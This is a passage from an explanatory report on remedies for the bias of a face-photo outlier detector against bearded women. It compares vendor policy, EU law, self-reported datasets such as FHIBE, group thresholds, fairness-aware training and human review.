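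Some companies have stopped offering gender classification. Google's image-labelling service dropped the labels "man" and "woman" in 2020 and uses "person" instead. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the parts of its face service that inferred attributes such as gender, age, facial hair and make-up. Amazon kept a binary gender prediction in its Rekognition service, with a warning that it reflects appearance and does not establish anyone's gender identity. Rekognition also predicts beards and moustaches, so a customer could still build the beard rule from its outputs.

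European law restricts such systems without banning them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but it does not prohibit inferring gender. The Act treats systems that infer other protected characteristics as high-risk and requires them to meet standards for data quality, documentation and human oversight. A gender classifier probably counts as high-risk. The prohibition also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets, so it would not stop a developer from using a gender rule to clean training images.

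### Better data and labels

All these remedies work better with pictures of the people concerned and labels those people chose themselves. The closest available dataset is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in 2025. Xiang and colleagues collected 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented and were paid. Participants reported their own pronouns, in six categories, and their own facial hair. They can withdraw at any time and keep the payment.

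The labels in Sony's FHIBE dataset separate visible features from traits a picture can't show, while CelebA mixes the two. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), quality checkers could add their own answer if they thought someone had wrongly described a visible feature, such as a facial hairstyle. Sony accepted the pronouns people gave, because nobody can check them against a picture.

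Detailed labels can also reveal why a system does worse for one group. Xiang and colleagues found that software that divides a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey or white facial hair badly. They also found that face-matching systems did worse on people who use she/her pronouns, and traced this to the group's more varied hairstyles. They point out that a developer could fix this by making the system less sensitive to changes in hairstyle, without collecting more pictures of a group that may already feel watched.

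FHIBE is of limited use for the beard rule. About 1,000 of its subjects use she/her. Even if 1% of them had a visible beard, which is a generous guess, that would be ten people with about six images each. After adjusting for repeated pictures of the same person, as before, those 60 images would carry as much information as 17 independent ones, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely.

The terms of use are a bigger obstacle. Hutiri and Hoag state that nobody may use FHIBE to infer the subjects' gender, to evaluate tools for biometric categorisation, or to train any model other than a tool that detects or reduces bias. The 2025 detector predicts a value for the attribute Male for every image, so running it on FHIBE would apparently break the terms. An auditor could test a detector that has no gender classifier and compare the results by self-reported pronouns. The restrictions protect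 the people in the pictures, but they also prevent the most direct test of the systems that misgender them.

The sample also underrepresents older people and people with lighter skin. Sony did not accept residents of mainland China or of four American states, including California and Texas, and participants had to pass a short English test. The pictures are easier than those on the web because most people stand near the middle of the frame and close to the camera.

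Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept about one in three, so each published image cost about $30. It spent about $450,000 more on checking, legal work and software, not counting the time of 25 staff. At $30 each, pictures of 400 bearded women would cost $12,000 and reduce the margin of error to about five percentage points, though finding 400 volunteers would be harder than paying them.

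An easier change is to let the gender classifier output "unknown". If it does so for a bearded face, the beard rule is neither satisfied nor broken, and the developer can set the detector to ignore the rule. This would help people whose faces the classifier labels "unknown", but not a bearded woman whom it confidently and correctly labels as not male. The classifier would also need training images labelled "unknown". CelebA has none, and FHIBE's terms do not allow its images to be used for training.

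### Thresholds for each group

An operator can leave the scores unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same false flag rate. The number of outliers missed depends on how the operator sets the thresholds. Suppose a single threshold has a false flag rate of 14% for most people and 27% for bearded women, and misses 5% of the outliers. Suppose also that all scores follow bell curves of equal width, that the classifiers describe 4% of the outliers as bearded and not male, and that those outliers score like the others.

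| Threshold | False flags, most people | False flags, bearded women | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| More lenient for bearded women only | 14% | 14% | 5.3% |
| More lenient for everyone | 6% | 14% | 12% |
| Stricter for everyone else | 27% | 27% | 2% |

A more lenient threshold for bearded women lets through few additional outliers, because few outliers resemble these women. Among those that do, the share missed rises from 5% to 12%, which matters if someone is deliberately trying to get past the system. The rates in the last row are also equal, but bearded women are no better off. An operator who reports only the gap between groups could present that result as a success.

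For bearded women, setting a separate threshold is almost the same as deleting the rule. With the illustrative weights, the combined detector's threshold would have to rise from −1.7 to about −0.9 to flag them at the same rate as young men. That flags exactly the same photographs as treating the rule as satisfied. A separate threshold is more useful for a group such as older people, whose scores may be high for reasons unrelated to any one rule.

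Group thresholds require a group label for each person at the moment of the decision, and Zhang and Sang object to them in general for this reason. Here the only labels come from the same classifiers that cause some of the errors. The alternative is to ask people their gender before judging their photograph, and many would reasonably refuse to answer.

Fairness-aware outlier detectors can avoid the question by using group labels only in training. FairOD, the autoencoder in Ding and colleagues' simulations, adds a penalty for the correlation between outlier scores and group membership. For small groups the penalty nearly vanishes. If a group makes up a share π of the data, and its scores are higher by d standard deviations, the correlation is roughly

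d × √(π(1 − π))

The gap between false flag rates of 14% and 27% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.47. If the group made up half the data, the correlation with group membership would be about 0.23. For a group of 139 images in CelebA, it is 0.012, so training would put little pressure on the detector to close the gap. Labels for many subgroups might not help either, since Davidson and Ravi found that a detector trained to be fair on single attributes did worse on combinations of them.

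### What happens after a flag

An operator can also leave the detector unchanged but send flagged photographs to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them automatically. A bearded woman would then face a delay rather than a refusal. European Union data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects.

Reviewing flagged photographs takes a lot of work when outliers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs are outliers, and the detector catches 95 of them and flags 14.2% of the rest. Reviewers then receive about 1,500 photographs, of which about 6% are outliers. At a minute each, the review takes 25 hours, mostly spent approving ordinary faces. Tired reviewers may start to approve everything or, worse, accept the detector's flags without checking them.

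Reviewers may also share the rule's assumption. The annotators in the student experiment judged boys more harshly after researchers primed them, and a message such as "not male, but has a beard" could have a similar effect. A sensible precaution is to have reviewers judge the picture before they see why the detector flagged it. Review doesn't help a bearded woman whom the classifier labels male, because her labels satisfy the rule and the detector doesn't flag her.

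Someone whose photograph is rejected needs an explanation she can use. Heilmann and colleagues show how a person could query a trained LTN for someone similar in their subgroup who got a different result. For example, the model put a 23-year-old unmarried man below the income threshold, and the nearest match above it was a 24-year-old married man with the same kind of job. That comparison gives the younger man grounds for a complaint. The face detector can simply report which rule the photograph broke.

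Advice on how to pass next time needs more care. Heilmann and colleagues distinguish features that people can change from those they cannot, or that it would be immoral to ask them to change, such as religion. A program that checked only whether a feature can physically change would advise a bearded woman to shave. If she is a Sikh who leaves her hair uncut, that advice amounts to asking her to set aside her religion.

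Applicants also need a route that does not depend on the photograph passing, such as a visit to an office or a form that lets them overrule the check. The British passport site had such a form in 2020. A Black student told the BBC that the checker kept reporting that her mouth was open, and that the site accepted her picture only after she wrote a comment explaining that it was closed and that she had big lips. She still had to explain her facial features to a government office, and a count of final refusals would not include her. Operators should record how many people have to use the second route and how long it takes them.

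### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it needs | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the rules | Published rules and weights, and a new test of every group | Readers overlook some rules, and an edit can move the harm to others |
| Penalise the worst group's rate in the search | Enough validation images from each group | Rates for tiny groups are mostly noise |
| State fairness in logic | Group labels and, for counterfactual fairness, realistic altered images | No guarantee, and little effect on small groups without separate statements |
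| Model the labelling errors | Estimated error rates for each group | CelebA has too few bearded women to estimate them |
| Remove gender | Little, for the rules themselves | Lipstick, hair and the networks' features still carry it |
| Collect self-reported data | Consent, money and willing participants | Rare groups stay small unless someone recruits them, and terms of use may bar the test |
| Set group thresholds | A group label at the moment of decision | Wrong labels, and more missed outliers in the lenient group |
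| Send flags to human reviewers | Staff and a route that does not depend on the photograph | Delay, shared assumptions, and wrong labels that cause no flag |
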